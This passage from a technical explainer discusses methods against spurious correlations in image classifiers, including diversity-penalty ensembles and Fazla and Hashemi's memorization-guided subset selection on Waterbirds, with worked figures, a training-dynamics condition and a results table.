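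The argument applies differently when the cues sometimes disagree in training. In case (c), the labels already favour the bird, so a network that follows the background has failed to use information in the data. In case (b), the data also identify a best rule, but it is not the one the designers want. The designers have to add the information that the background will stop being reliable, which they do by defining groups and requiring high accuracy on the worst group.

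### Training predictors to disagree

Unlabelled photographs can show where two rules differ, though not which is right. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini and colleagues use this to train a second network that fits the same labels as the first but contradicts it elsewhere. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two networks assign to "water bird". The second network minimises

training loss + α · E[−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))],

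where the average runs over unlabelled photographs and α sets the weight of the second term. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random.

Suppose the first network follows the background and gives a gull in a forest a 1% chance of being a water bird. If the second network also gives 1%, the penalty for that photograph is 3.9. If it gives 99%, the penalty is 0.02. Of the four rules that fit the data in case (a), the bird rule is the only one that contradicts the background on every photograph where the cues conflict, so it has the lowest penalty.

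In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues train several output layers on a shared network to give independent, rather than opposite, answers on unlabelled target data. They measure dependence by mutual information, the number of bits of information one answer gives about the other. Suppose the target photographs show two kinds of bird in equal numbers, and each bird is equally likely to appear on either of two backgrounds. Two predictors that both follow the background then share 1 bit, while a bird predictor and a background predictor share none. Lee and colleagues then use a few labelled target examples to choose which predictor to keep.

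This works only if the unlabelled photographs break the correlation between bird and background. If the background matched the bird in 95% of them, the bird and background predictors would share 0.71 bits of information. If it always matched, they would share the full bit, and the objective would score them the same as two copies of the same rule.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), Teney and colleagues train several predictors, penalise them for responding to changes in the same parts of the input, and then select one. They do not need target photographs during training. Predictors that fit the training labels equally well cannot be ranked by those labels, so selecting one requires extra information.

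These methods use an explicit penalty, unlike the plain ensembles of Shah and colleagues, whose members all learned the same feature. The penalty can push a predictor away from the easiest feature, but it can also push it towards a rule that uses neither that feature nor the intended one. There are more such rules when a photograph contains more features.

### A method that uses no group labels

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select a small part of the training set and train an ordinary network on it. They report a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds without using group labels in training or validation.

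One method starts by training a deliberately biased network for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass through the data, it gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which strengthens whatever the network learned first. It then freezes that network and trains a second one, adding the second network's output to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. Where the first network is already right and confident, the second has little to learn, so it learns mainly from the other examples.

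The method gives each example two scores, which are its average losses over the training of each network. Average loss takes less compute than the memorisation score it replaces, which measures how much less often a network classifies an example correctly if that example is missing from its training set. Clustering separates the examples with high loss in the first network, which are meant to be the exceptions. The method keeps these first, then fills the remaining places with other examples, using the second score to cover a range of difficulty.

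Their theory gives a condition for the first network to reveal the exceptions. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and α the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. At the start of training, the network is equally unsure about every example. All examples push the core part of its output in the right direction, so that part grows at a rate of β_c/2. For the spurious part, a share α of the examples pushes one way and 1 − α the other, which gives a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. On an exception, the two parts oppose each other, and the loss rises at first if

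β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The spurious feature has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and more than five times as strong when α = 0.6. If the condition fails, the early loss no longer separates exceptions from ordinary examples in this way. The proof covers only the start of training, in a very wide network that processes the two features with separate weights. Also, no one can measure β_c and β_s directly from a photograph.

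The selection seems to work on real networks. For the 100 Waterbirds pictures with the highest second score, the scores were very similar to those from a network trained on the birds without backgrounds (a cosine similarity of 0.92). The table shows how accuracy changes with the share of the training set that the method keeps. The second column gives our calculation of the largest share the 240 exceptions could make up.

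| Pictures kept | Exceptions among them, at most | Worst group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| 20% | 25% | 90.6 | 96.7 |
| 40% | 13% | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| 60% | 8% | 83.5 | 95.1 |
| 100% (no selection) | 5% | 81.2 | 98.0 |

At 10%, the method comes close to balanced subsampling, but it uses an automatic guess instead of group labels. Keeping all the true exceptions and a random sample of the rest, which requires group labels, gave 92.7%.

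Part of the information comes from the 240 exceptions, whose ordinary labels already match the bird rather than the background. Without them, the biased network could fit every example, and its mistakes would provide no information about the background. Another part comes from the assumption that a network learns the unwanted feature first.

The settings are a third possible source. Fazla and Hashemi did no tuning themselves. They copied the architecture and training settings most common in earlier studies, many of which used group-labelled validation sets. The user also has to decide how many pictures to keep. A user who chose by mean accuracy would keep them all, because the full training set has the highest mean in the table, and would lose the method's benefit.

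Waterbirds is a weak test of such a method, because keeping only the 10% of pictures that are hardest for an ordinary network early in training gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%. The same rule gave only 35.2% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, where Fazla and Hashemi's method reached 79.4%. On coloured digits whose colour matches the class 99.5% of the time, the rule gave 52.7% and their method 83.4%. These results are better evidence than the Waterbirds score that separating the two features helps.

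However, all four of their datasets satisfy the assumption that the easier feature is the unwanted one. If the task in Waterbirds were to classify the backgrounds and the birds were the distraction, a network that learned the backgrounds first would have low loss on pictures with a misleading bird. The high-loss examples would be unclear scenes and labelling errors, and the method would prioritize those.
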